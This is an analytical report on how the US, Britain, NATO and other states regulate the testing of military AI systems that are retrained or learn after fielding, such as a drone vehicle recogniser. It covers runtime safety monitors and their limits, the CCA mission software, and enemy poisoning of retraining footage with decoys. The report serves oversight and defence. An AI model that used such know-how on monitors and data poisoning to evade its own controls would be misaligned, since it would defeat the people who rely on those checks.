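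By law, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and report annually, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. These reporting duties do not specify how to test an update. The defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires a standardised framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon already uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

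### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09. It also requires a review of the directive every year after that, to keep up with the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The yearly review covers the policy, not individual weapons, so it would not by itself require retesting of any fielded model.

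The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to follow. The duty to notify Congress doesn't require the Pentagon to tell the public, so it could have revised the directive without publishing it.

The revision's definitions could matter as much as its testing rules, because the definitions determine which systems must be tested. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, and describes a basic disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

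The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing, evaluation, verification and validation for AI in national security. The Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit them. The methods are to cover the "sustainment" of high-security AI systems, which ought to include what happens after an update. The president's science and technology assistant and the National Cyber Director will review the methods first, and they will be published only "where appropriate". The National Security Agency's role suggests an emphasis on protecting systems from attack and theft. Such protection matters for a recogniser too, but it does not ensure that the model can recognise a tank in snow.

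Under the memorandum's policy on assurance, all AI that the national security agencies adopt should be designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.

The memorandum's definition of robustness bears most directly on change after fielding. A robust system can maintain "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even "outside intended operating conditions". This goes further than the Declaration and the Pentagon's AI principles, which call for testing within a system's defined uses. Under this definition, the army couldn't excuse the recogniser's poor results in snow by saying it was intended for bare ground. But the memorandum doesn't say what level of performance is enough, so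 the definition doesn't rule out even Maven's reported 30% for tanks in snow.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". To monitor outcomes, the unit would have to find out whether the vehicles the recogniser marked as trucks were trucks, which a log of the marks alone cannot show. The definition sets no time limit for corrective action. An operator who stops an attack in time to save the people in the hut meets it, but so might a developer who retrains the model a month later, too late to save them.

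The policy requires agencies to design for these qualities and to conduct "rigorous" testing, but the memorandum sets no pass mark for either. It also revokes the previous administration's National Security Memorandum-25 and its associated guidance. A separate clause covers suppliers that alter or disable a system. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not an external regulator, accountable for the use of AI. The department would therefore be responsible for noticing if one of its own programmes tested an update badly.

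### The House and Senate texts for fiscal 2027

Members of Congress have used the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 to respond to these changes. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Secretary a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. It would specify which subjects the policies must cover but leave the rules themselves to the Pentagon. The revised policies would have to cover software that supports or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including software for planning operations and developing targets. Recognition software on an unarmed reconnaissance drone would probably fall within that description,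 as would much of Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called extending the policies to such software a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The required contents include criteria and procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities following material changes to software, models, data, or operational context". This list of changes is better than the directive's because it names models and data separately from software. A new data feed or a move to another front would count if the change was material. The bill's reference to "fielding" is less reassuring, because the committee's summary describes the aim as "rapid revalidation", which means checking a changed system again. The required contents do also include operational testing in proportion to risk and timelines for re-evaluating systems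 already approved.

A second provision would require the Pentagon to set up a framework aimed at deploying AI systems on its department-wide platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would include a registry to track each system's version history and performance, and would have to comply with existing testing requirements. However, the bill's required metrics cover only how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system. The Pentagon would have to report its speed to Congress every year but not the quality of its tests, which would give it a reason to cut testing short.

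The House draft would also create a central programme for reporting AI incidents. Incidents would include some near misses, as well as events in which a system materially degrades mission performance in real or realistic conditions, even if nobody is harmed. If the recogniser began to miss most vehicles after the first snowfall, the unit would have to report it promptly. For problems serious enough to need a department-wide response, officials would have to confirm that mitigation measures were in place before units kept using the system. The Secretary would have to protect from retaliation people who report in good faith.

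The Senate committee approved a more demanding text on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the text would require operators to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its operation, with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Systems would have to give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. A repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

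The Senate committee wants the operational test director, whose office faces a large budget cut, to ensure that weapons function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Directive 3000.09 has included those words since 2012, and a defense secretary can remove them by signing a new directive. If they became law, only Congress could remove the requirement. The committee would also put the directive's senior review into law.

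| Subject | House draft, May 2026 | Senate committee text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules | The Pentagon writes them, covering a list of subjects | The law sets many of them directly |
| Human intervention | "Realistic and combat-effective" requirements for operator intervention and override | Supervision, intervention or termination, and manual control |
| Records | "Appropriate" requirements for auditability and traceability | Records of target selection data and logic |
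| Operational testing | In proportion to mission risk and consequences | Realistic environments and adaptive adversaries |
| Incidents | Central reporting programme | Incident repository |

A separate bill, Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), goes further on monitoring. It would require continuous monitoring "to the greatest extent possible" for changes that call for new tests or a new legal review. The monitoring would have to give confidence that a weapon still functions as intended, complies with the law, avoids unintended engagements and resists interference. It would therefore cover a recogniser that missed half of the enemy's tanks. The directive's narrower monitoring rule could overlook that failure because it might cause no unintended engagements.

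### What the negotiated bill keeps

The Senate committee reported its bill on 15 June, but a vote to take it up failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Negotiators then produced a combined text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

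Its title on research and testing has three relevant sections. Section 212 concerns deputy directors of operational test and evaluation and the availability of annual reports. Section 217 has the same heading as a House proposal for a repository of test facilities and regional test hubs. In the House draft, the repository was to list every facility in the country that the Pentagon could use, including those of universities and companies. The hubs could be inside or outside the United States, and the official choosing their locations would have to consider whether the region allowed realistic simulation of threats and environmental conditions. Testers could use a site with snow and trees, for example, to check whether a recogniser trained in the desert still works there.

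Section 218 is about improving an alternative test and evaluation pathway for designated acquisition programmes. It has the same heading as a section of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The negotiated bill also has a section on operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels.

These sections cover the people, places and procedures for testing, and their headings do not mention AI models that change. The House put its provisions on Directive 3000.09, 30-day deployment and incident reporting in a different title, on cyberspace matters, so the testing title does not show what happened to them. Until Congress passes the bill and the president signs it, the 2023 directive remains the main American rule on testing a changed weapon.

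### Speed and stricter testing

The administration argues that slow procedures put the military at a disadvantage. In the memorandum, the White House blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for holding back the adoption of AI while competitors fielded their own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 for a similar reason. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to address an acquisition system that isn't keeping pace with technological change.

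Delaying an update can do harm. In wooded country, the retrained recogniser described earlier gets 93.2% of vehicles right and the old one 91%, or 68 errors per 1,000 vehicles instead of 90. If a full test takes 90 days, the unit uses the worse model during that time and makes 22 extra errors for every 1,000 vehicles it sees. Anyone who wants a full test before every release has to accept extra errors like these.

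Supporters of stricter rules worry as much about who sets the limits as about any particular test. Liang attributes the wave of Senate bills to growing unease over the administration's revisions of Pentagon policy on AI. The Senate text tries to define the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never been clearly defined. It still supports the technology, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. The House committee wants speed and testing too, but it would trust the department to balance them.

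The Senate's approach seems better for setting minimum requirements, because a department under orders to adopt AI faster is badly placed to decide alone how much testing it can skip. But statutes are slow to amend, so a law that required a specific test method could be outdated within a few years. Congress could require a test before every release and let the operational test director choose the method, which would combine the firmness of the 2012 directive with the flexibility of the 2023 one.

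Such a requirement need not cost much time. Suppose that nine releases in ten were as good as the retrained version, while the tenth, because of a labelling mistake, scored 20 percentage points below the old model. With no tests at all, and with each release compared with the old model, the losses would slightly outweigh the gains:

(9 × 2.2 points) − 20 points = −0.2 points

A check on 200 vehicles filmed in the same woods would be enough to catch the bad release. With that many vehicles, the sampling error around a score of 91% is about four points either way, so a fall to 71% would be obvious. The army would need a much larger test to detect a fall of half a point.

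## What Britain, NATO and other states require

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), covers far more systems than the American directive on autonomous weapons and explicitly addresses retraining and online learning. It applies to everything from weapons to personnel software, but excludes things such as web search and low-risk office tools. The first example on its list of covered systems is software that detects and identifies objects for reconnaissance, so if the army with the drones were British, the rules would apply to its vehicle recogniser even on an unarmed aircraft.

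In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as they can. In a cover note, the ministry softens even the compulsory requirements. It calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development, and it tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

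### Who owns the risk, and who approves

The UK Ministry of Defence requires each of its main organisations, such as the Army, to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all have done so, according to its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). This officer makes sure that the organisation's AI projects have adequate assurance, meaning evidence that justifies confidence in a system. When developers hand a system over to an operational organisation, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's board must also send a yearly statement of ethical assurance to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

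A system's risk owner must judge throughout its life whether the evidence for it is good enough. Before reusing a model, which includes retraining it, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have the information they need about its assumptions, known errors and intended conditions. The recogniser's risk owner would have to make 26 such judgements in the first year.

The level of approval depends on a rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its severity:

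| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

Officials rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Because an analyst checks each of the recogniser's marks, the Army might rate the risk as moderate and approve the recogniser without referring it to more senior officials. But if a new version produces three times as many marks and the unit has no more people to check them, the safeguard is weaker than the Army assumed when it rated the risk.

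The ministry requires a fresh assessment when "material changes to scope or outputs" suggest that the overall risk has changed. An update that sent marks straight to an armed drone would clearly qualify, and ministry policy already singles out AI used in attacks for special attention. A tripling in the number of marks should also qualify, but someone would have to notice it before a reassessment could begin. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until the right level of authority has reviewed it. This rule is stricter than the Political Declaration, which asks states only to have safeguards such as the ability to switch a system off.

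### Evidence, retraining and online learning

Much of the evidence that JSP 936 requires concerns a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. Tests must cover the whole domain, including its edges and realistic rare cases. Testers must also show that the system behaves safely outside it. If snow was outside the recogniser's domain, the recogniser wouldn't have to identify tanks in snow, but it would have to fail safely, perhaps by warning the analyst not to rely on it.

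Developers must also record the mix of data they expect the system to encounter. For the recogniser, this would have been mostly vehicles on open ground. Staff must then monitor the operating environment to check that the system stays within its domain. When the unit moved into the woods, anyone comparing the new mix with the recorded one would have seen the difference, even though the approval test had included trees. Under the Declaration, by contrast, a broad definition of the recogniser's use could have hidden the change.

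The rule on retraining requires developers who update a model, for example with new training data, to test both its existing and its new behaviour, using regression tests among other methods. One purpose is to detect "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. Users must also take part in testing after retraining. A team would have to test the retrained recogniser on open ground, where its score fell, as well as among trees, where it rose.

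But JSP 936 doesn't specify how large a loss in performance is acceptable, or whether to compare a new version with the last one or with the approved baseline, so small losses could still add up unnoticed. It also requires performance monitoring at "an appropriate rate", but leaves the risk owner to work out what that rate is.

The wording on online learning is weaker. If a system will modify itself in use, planners "should" set out how they will control the learning and maintain confidence in the system. A separate compulsory rule requires processes for assuring any AI that is intended to be modified. The ministry doesn't ban online learning, and it doesn't require a test after a system learns something and before it acts on it. The hypothetical aircraft receiver that adjusts its own classifier in flight could therefore comply if its developers had good evidence about the adjustments it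 might make. Without that evidence, another provision would apply, which forbids the ministry from adopting a system when the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk.

These requirements have been hard to put into practice. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 analysis by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who identified eight areas of difficulty, including evidence management and human-AI interaction. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the duties to monitor and re-assure modified models have not yet become specific contract terms. Without such terms, suppliers may have little reason to pay for the work.

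### British guidance since 2024

JSP 936 was meant to have a second part containing guidance. *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying an ethics tool for defence AI projects, describes Part 2 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that the public cannot obtain. The public can therefore read who approves a "major" risk, but not the detailed method for rating a risk as major.

In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook for practitioners. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, it provides templates for "model cards", short documents that are kept up to date on a model's purpose, performance and limits, and for "system cards", which cover the wider system and its environment. A system card could record a lowered cut-off or a new data feed. The handbook treats assurance as a cycle. Its section on law and ethics was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

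The UK Ministry of Defence is also changing its general approach to testing. Its *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* guidance, updated in January 2026, argues that testing should continue throughout a system's life and "increasingly doesn't need to be a segregated gateway activity". The ministry expects some systems may need updates within minutes or hours. It also wants more testing in simulation and in the field, including during operations, partly because realistic live tests of large connected systems cost too much.

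Gathering more evidence from the field makes sense for a recogniser, since no test range has every kind of terrain. Removing the gate is riskier, because even if testing becomes a continuous flow of data, someone still needs the authority to hold back a bad version, and the guidance does not assign that authority for AI updates.

Pressure for speed is growing. According to CSIS, the ministry has had a three-month fast-track process for buying software and AI since April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took 6.5 years on average. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the defence secretary and the ministry's senior leaders promised in June to take a new strategic approach to AI. They also undertook to work with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to explore ways to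 "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". A platform that could do this would greatly help with fortnightly updates, but so far it is only an ambition. The Defence AI Centre already has a smaller testing platform, the AI Model Arena, which CSIS describes as a working pilot without permanent funding.

Six months earlier, the ministry had asked its outside ethics advisers how to update its policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the advisers wanted more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI and to ways for a person to disagree with the machine. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026. That version still appears to be the latest published.

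### NATO's principles and the missing standard

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use in its 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles apply to all kinds of AI. NATO describes them as a baseline for its members that does not replace national or international obligations.

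The principles of reliability and governability matter most after fielding. The reliability principle requires each application to have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and members commit to testing its safety, security and robustness within those uses across its entire life cycle. The Declaration later adopted much the same wording, so the problem of broadly defined uses arises here too.

Governability requires that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Detection is the harder part. When the recogniser's error rate rose in the woods, the screen looked normal. Checking a sample of its marks would have revealed some of the errors but none of the vehicles it had missed, so the unit would also have had to search unmarked video by hand. Without these checks, a unit might not know that it should switch the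 system off.

In February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard meant to turn the principles into something engineers could use. The standard was due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The British ministry still described it as under development in November 2024, and NATO does not appear to have published it since. Under the board's plan, project owners inside NATO are to assess themselves periodically against the principles and comply with the standard "once issued". Member states "may choose" to use the board's toolkits.

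The 2024 revision of NATO's strategy calls for more standards, review processes and an alliance-wide network for testing AI, but it contains no specific rule on retrained models or online learning. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated in November 2026, describes a plan to bring new technology into members' armed forces within 24 months, partly by creating NATO standards of approval. For now, programme managers have to rely on national rules to judge whether an updated recognition model is "reliable" in NATO's sense.

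### France, the Netherlands and the EU exclusion

France has addressed learning weapons more directly. In an opinion published in April 2021, its defence ethics committee, which advises the defence minister, recommended renouncing fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these as weapons that can change their own operating rules, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use, and can decide to act without military command assessing the situation.

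The French definition requires both conditions to hold, just as China's requires all five characteristics, so it also rules out few weapons. A weapon that, during flight, refined how it recognizes tanks might well stay within its framework, depending on how the designers had written that framework. The French definition does have one advantage, because testers can try to push a weapon past its framework's limits before anyone fields it.

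In a 2017 paper for the UN weapons talks, the Netherlands defined an autonomous weapon as one that attacks targets matching "predefined criteria" after a human has decided to deploy it. If the criterion is "tank", retraining can change which objects the system matches to it, even if the wording stays the same. The definition helps in deciding who is responsible for an attack, but not when to repeat a test.

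European Union law does not fill these gaps, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the Act, a high-risk civilian system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes the system makes through continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. If the recogniser's developer sold the same model to a civilian police force, the Act could apply to that sale but not to the sale to the army.

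### One system under several sets of rules

| Document | Binding on | Rule on updates | Rule on online learning | Who approves | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936, Part 1 | British defence organisations | Test existing and new behaviour | Allowed; planners "should" set out controls | Depends on risk rating | Part 1 in full, minus internal references |
| NATO principles | Members, as a political commitment | Life-cycle testing; silent on retraining | Silent | Silent | Principles and strategy summaries |
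| French committee's definition | Nobody; advice to the minister | Silent | Covers self-changing weapons only if they also act without command | Silent | Yes |
| Dutch definition | Nobody; a policy statement | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09 | US Department of Defense | "Appropriate" verification, validation and testing | No separate rule | Top officials, for certain autonomous weapons | Yes |

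These differences matter when allies use one system together. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that an update may change a system after its legal review, and that allied systems that share targeting data may act outside another state's caveats, the restrictions that state places on its own forces.

Suppose two allies both use the recogniser and put its marks on a shared map. One fields each new version after a short test. The other takes 90 days to approve a version and so runs about six versions behind. In wooded country the older version gets 90 vehicles in 1,000 wrong and the newer one 68. If the new version's errors are all ones that the old version also makes, the two disagree about whether they have found and correctly labelled a vehicle in 22 cases. If they make entirely different errors, they disagree in 158:

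90 + 68 = 158

An officer looking at the shared map may not know which version of the AI system produced a given mark, or that their own government has not approved that version.

The allies could agree to run only versions that both have approved, but the ally that approves versions faster would then have to use a worse model for three months. They could instead run different versions and attach the version number to every mark, so that each state can filter out marks from versions it doesn't accept. This keeps the better model in use, though a commander may be reluctant to ignore a mark identifying a truck as an ambulance just because the version's approval is late.

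Under Britain's JSP 936, when Britain uses another country's AI, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, which includes obtaining a statement of ethical assurance. When Britain shares its own AI, the officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy. JSP 936 does not specify whether a partner's statement must be renewed each time the partner retrains the model.

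*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that states register their systems and record their caveats, with automatic checks on both sides enforcing the same version of those caveats. This could stop one ally's software from giving another ally's system a forbidden task, but the checks would not establish whether the latest recogniser can distinguish a truck from a hut. To establish that, each state must either repeat the other's tests or trust the results. Trusting them would be much easier if both states had tested to the certification standard that NATO planned to finish in 2023.

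## Setting limits on change before a system is fielded

Before an army fields an AI system, it has to decide how much of the system may change afterwards. It can freeze the model, release retrained versions only after a check, let the system learn in use within fixed bounds, or let it learn in use without bounds. Allowing more change lets the system respond faster to the enemy, but makes the approval test a less reliable guide to the version the unit is running. The army can also set different limits for different parts of one machine. A drone might have frozen flight controls and a recogniser that gets a new version every two weeks.

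### From a frozen model to open-ended learning

Developers freeze a model by fixing its parameters at approval, and units run that version until the army approves a replacement. Every drone therefore runs the model that passed the approval test, and investigators can rerun it on the recorded video after an accident. There is little reason not to freeze a program that reads serial numbers off spare parts.

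Freezing a model has a drawback in combat because the enemy can learn what fools it. If tank crews discover that netting over the gun barrel keeps the recogniser from marking them, the netting will work until the model changes. An enemy can also hide some capabilities until the fighting starts. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026) transcribes a February 2026 panel at which the moderator asked Air Force officers how they would update combat drones when a war brought surprises such as "adversary war reserve modes". These are radar and radio settings that a force avoids using in peacetime, so developers have no recordings of them to train on. A classifier would keep misreading them while it was frozen.

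Freezing the model doesn't prevent drift either, as the recogniser's move into the woods showed. An AI agent's memory can also change while its model stays frozen. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that keeps the picture of a battle up to date from one watch to the next. It passes on observations and its own inferences without distinguishing them, so the relieving officer can't tell a sighting from a guess. Freezing the memory too would preserve the agent that the testers examined, but the agent could no longer update the picture. An army could instead clear the memory at each change of watch, except for entries that an officer has confirmed. The agent would lose some useful context, but unconfirmed guesses would last for one watch at most.

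With checked releases, developers retrain the model away from operations, and the army fields the new version only if it passes a test. Each version is a fixed file, so testers can examine it before anyone depends on it, and a unit can return to the previous version if the new one performs poorly. The main drawback is delay. Suppose developers collect footage every two weeks and the check takes a week. If an enemy introduces camouflage netting that fools the model the day after a collection, the netting will remain effective for nearly three weeks, even if retraining takes no time.

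Retraining on recent footage also gives the enemy some influence over the model. If the enemy parks decoys where the drones will film them, and the people labelling the footage mistake them for tanks, the next version will learn to mark decoys as tanks. The check will miss this if its test images contain the same mislabelled decoys, so the test images should come from another source.

Bounded online learning avoids the wait. Designers choose in advance which parts of the model may adjust themselves in use, and by how much. For example, the recogniser might adapt a single number in its model, a brightness correction, as daylight fades. It could do so within seconds and without a radio link, which matters when the enemy is jamming. Testers can cover such a range by repeating the approval test at, say, five settings. But if ten numbers may each take five settings, the combinations run into millions:

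5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

The army can test bounded learning thoroughly only if very few numbers can change, or if it can show that the numbers don't affect one another. The enemy may also be able to influence the adjustment, for example by using smoke or bright lights to push the correction to one end of its range before driving vehicles past in the shade. The army should therefore assume that the enemy can hold the setting at its worst value, and approve the range only if the recogniser still performs acceptably at that value.

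Open-ended online learning lets any part of the model change by any amount. In principle, the system could adapt to a vehicle its designers had never heard of, but testers would have no fixed model to examine.

The system would also have no one to give it the right answers in flight, so it would mostly have to treat its own confident guesses as correct. The Air Force's experimental targeting program was 90% confident but right perhaps 25% of the time. If it had trained itself on its own detections, it would have learned about three wrong labels for every right one. An army should rule out open-ended learning for any system that helps choose targets. Such learning is easier to defend where a separate mechanism can contain the effects of learned errors, as when software learns to save fuel while another system keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground.

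### How a runtime limit works

That separate mechanism is a runtime limit. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design called Simplex, which engineers first proposed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines. It has an advanced controller that engineers do not fully trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that watches the machine and selects which controller runs it.

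Suppose an AI program steers a fixed-wing drone that must not cross a border. The safe controller needs to do only one thing, which is to turn away in level flight at a bank angle of 45 degrees. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the radius of such a turn as the speed squared, divided by gravity times the tangent of the bank angle. At 30 metres per second, that is:

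30² ÷ (9.81 × tan 45°) ≈ 92 m

A drone flying straight at the border must therefore start its turn at least 92 metres away. Many times a second, the monitor calculates whether the drone would stay inside if it began the turn now, and it hands control to the safe controller before the answer becomes no. It can't wait for the drone to reach the border, because a drone that is 50 metres inside and heading straight out has broken no rule yet but can no longer turn in time.

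The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back to the AI program. If it did so as soon as the drone was safe, the program might steer for the border again, and control would switch back and forth between the two. Nesti and colleagues warn that such switching can make a machine unstable. One remedy is to hand back control only when the drone is well inside the border.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller doesn't need to be able to do the advanced controller's job. For example, a safe controller that only flies a drone in circles is useless for reconnaissance, but it keeps the drone from crossing the border.

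American F-16s already carry a runtime limit that treats the human pilot as the untrusted controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

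A runtime limit works the same way whatever produces the commands, so engineers don't need to verify it again when the main controller changes, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. That is a great advantage for software with 26 updates a year. But they think engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. A runtime limit also adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack, so they advise against one where a simple controller could do the whole job.

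Newer designs blend the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly. In the system that Singletary and colleagues built, the aircraft receives

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × safe command

where λ (lambda) rises from near 0 to 1 as the safety margin shrinks. In September 2024 they tried it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 test scenarios. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, location and g-force. The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it never crossed the boundary of its airspace. It did exceed the g limit slightly, by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft responded less simply than the mathematical model that the limit relied on.

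The tests used a human pilot rather than an AI program, but a pilot trying to break the rules is a reasonable stand-in for a faulty program. The small overshoots are a more important concern. A runtime limit is guaranteed to hold only where its model of the aircraft is accurate, and the model in these tests left out wind. In the border example, the drone takes 4.8 seconds to turn parallel to the border. A tailwind of 10 metres per second would carry it at least 48 metres further in that time, so a switching rule set at 92 metres would fail.

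Runtime limits suit altitude and location because a monitor can measure both directly and a safe response exists when a limit is breached. Target recognition meets neither condition. To check whether an object is a tank, the monitor would need a second recogniser that was simpler than the first and right when the first was wrong, and an army that had one that good would use it as the main recogniser.

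A monitor can still enforce rules around the decision, such as blocking any strike within 500 metres of a hospital on the map, but it could not detect that a vehicle on an open road is an ambulance. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends runtime checks beyond collision avoidance to whether a command leaves the mission achievable. Its checks cover problems such as restricted areas and missed checkpoints, which still concern where the vehicle goes rather than how it identifies what it sees.

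### Replaceable mission software on combat drones

The US Air Force has similarly divided the software in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Flight software keeps the aircraft safely in the air, while separate mission software determines how to carry out a fighter pilot's instructions. An officer on the February panel compared the mission software to "the pilot in the seat". A government-owned standard defines how the two kinds of software connect, so that the Air Force can replace one without rebuilding the other.

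On 24 February 2026, a YFQ-44A drone flew a series of tests with Shield AI's mission software, then switched to Anduril's in the air and repeated them (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*). The Air Force later chose six mission software suppliers, funded three of them to compete, and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027 (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). By November, Shield AI's software had flown the drones in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). On 1 December, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the rival YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile at a simulated target.

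The officers want to make changes quickly. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with the drones, told the panel he would like to report a fault after a flight and have the fix loaded the next morning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* notes that suppliers can update mission software without worrying about the aircraft's safety, because the flight software is already settled.

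That is a good reason to worry less about crashes, but the division does nothing to prevent a wrongful attack. After a bad update to the mission software, a drone could fly perfectly and still attack the wrong aircraft. The February flight showed that the connection between the two kinds of software works, but it did not show that either supplier's program can tell friend from enemy.

The Air Force's payment terms for the software could also affect which faults suppliers fix first. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs and addresses their feedback. Pilots will readily notice a clumsy turn but may not notice that the software misidentified an aircraft if nobody fired at it. The Air Force should therefore include identification errors from tests in the feedback that determines the fee.

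### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical AI also face the problem of frequent updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with it through a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits along with the device. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without seeking separate authorisation for each significant one. The agency finalised its guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

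Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of such a plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. For example, the maker of a hypothetical program that finds suspicious spots in lung scans might describe one change, retraining on images from two more brands of scanner. In the test protocol, the maker would specify which scans to use, which to keep back for testing, and what score the new version must reach. In the impact assessment, it might identify a risk that the program gets better on the new scanners but misses more small spots on the old ones, and explain how the tests would reveal this.

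The greatest benefit for a military programme would be that the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before it knows how the new version will score. An army that waits for the results before deciding how large a drop in performance is acceptable will be tempted to accept whatever drop it finds, especially if the unit at the front is asking for the update.

The plan is harder to apply in combat because data are scarcer and harder to verify. A hospital can collect thousands of scans and learn from later biopsies which spots were cancer, but a drone unit seldom finds out whether a vehicle it marked as a truck was one. Even if the unit filmed 30 vehicles in snow every two weeks and confirmed what they all were, it would need about 14 weeks to gather the 200 required for a rough check, and the snow might melt before then.

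A manufacturer of medical scanners can predict most of the changes it will want to make, but an army faces enemies who adapt to deceive its systems, so its most urgent updates will be responses to things that nobody predicted. A military plan should therefore describe kinds of change, not their causes. For example, "retraining on new footage, with the same vehicle types" would cover an update made because the enemy had started hiding vehicles under netting, even if nobody had foreseen that tactic. The army would also have to keep parts of the plan secret, because an enemy who knew what makes a unit stop using a version of the system could try to make that happen.

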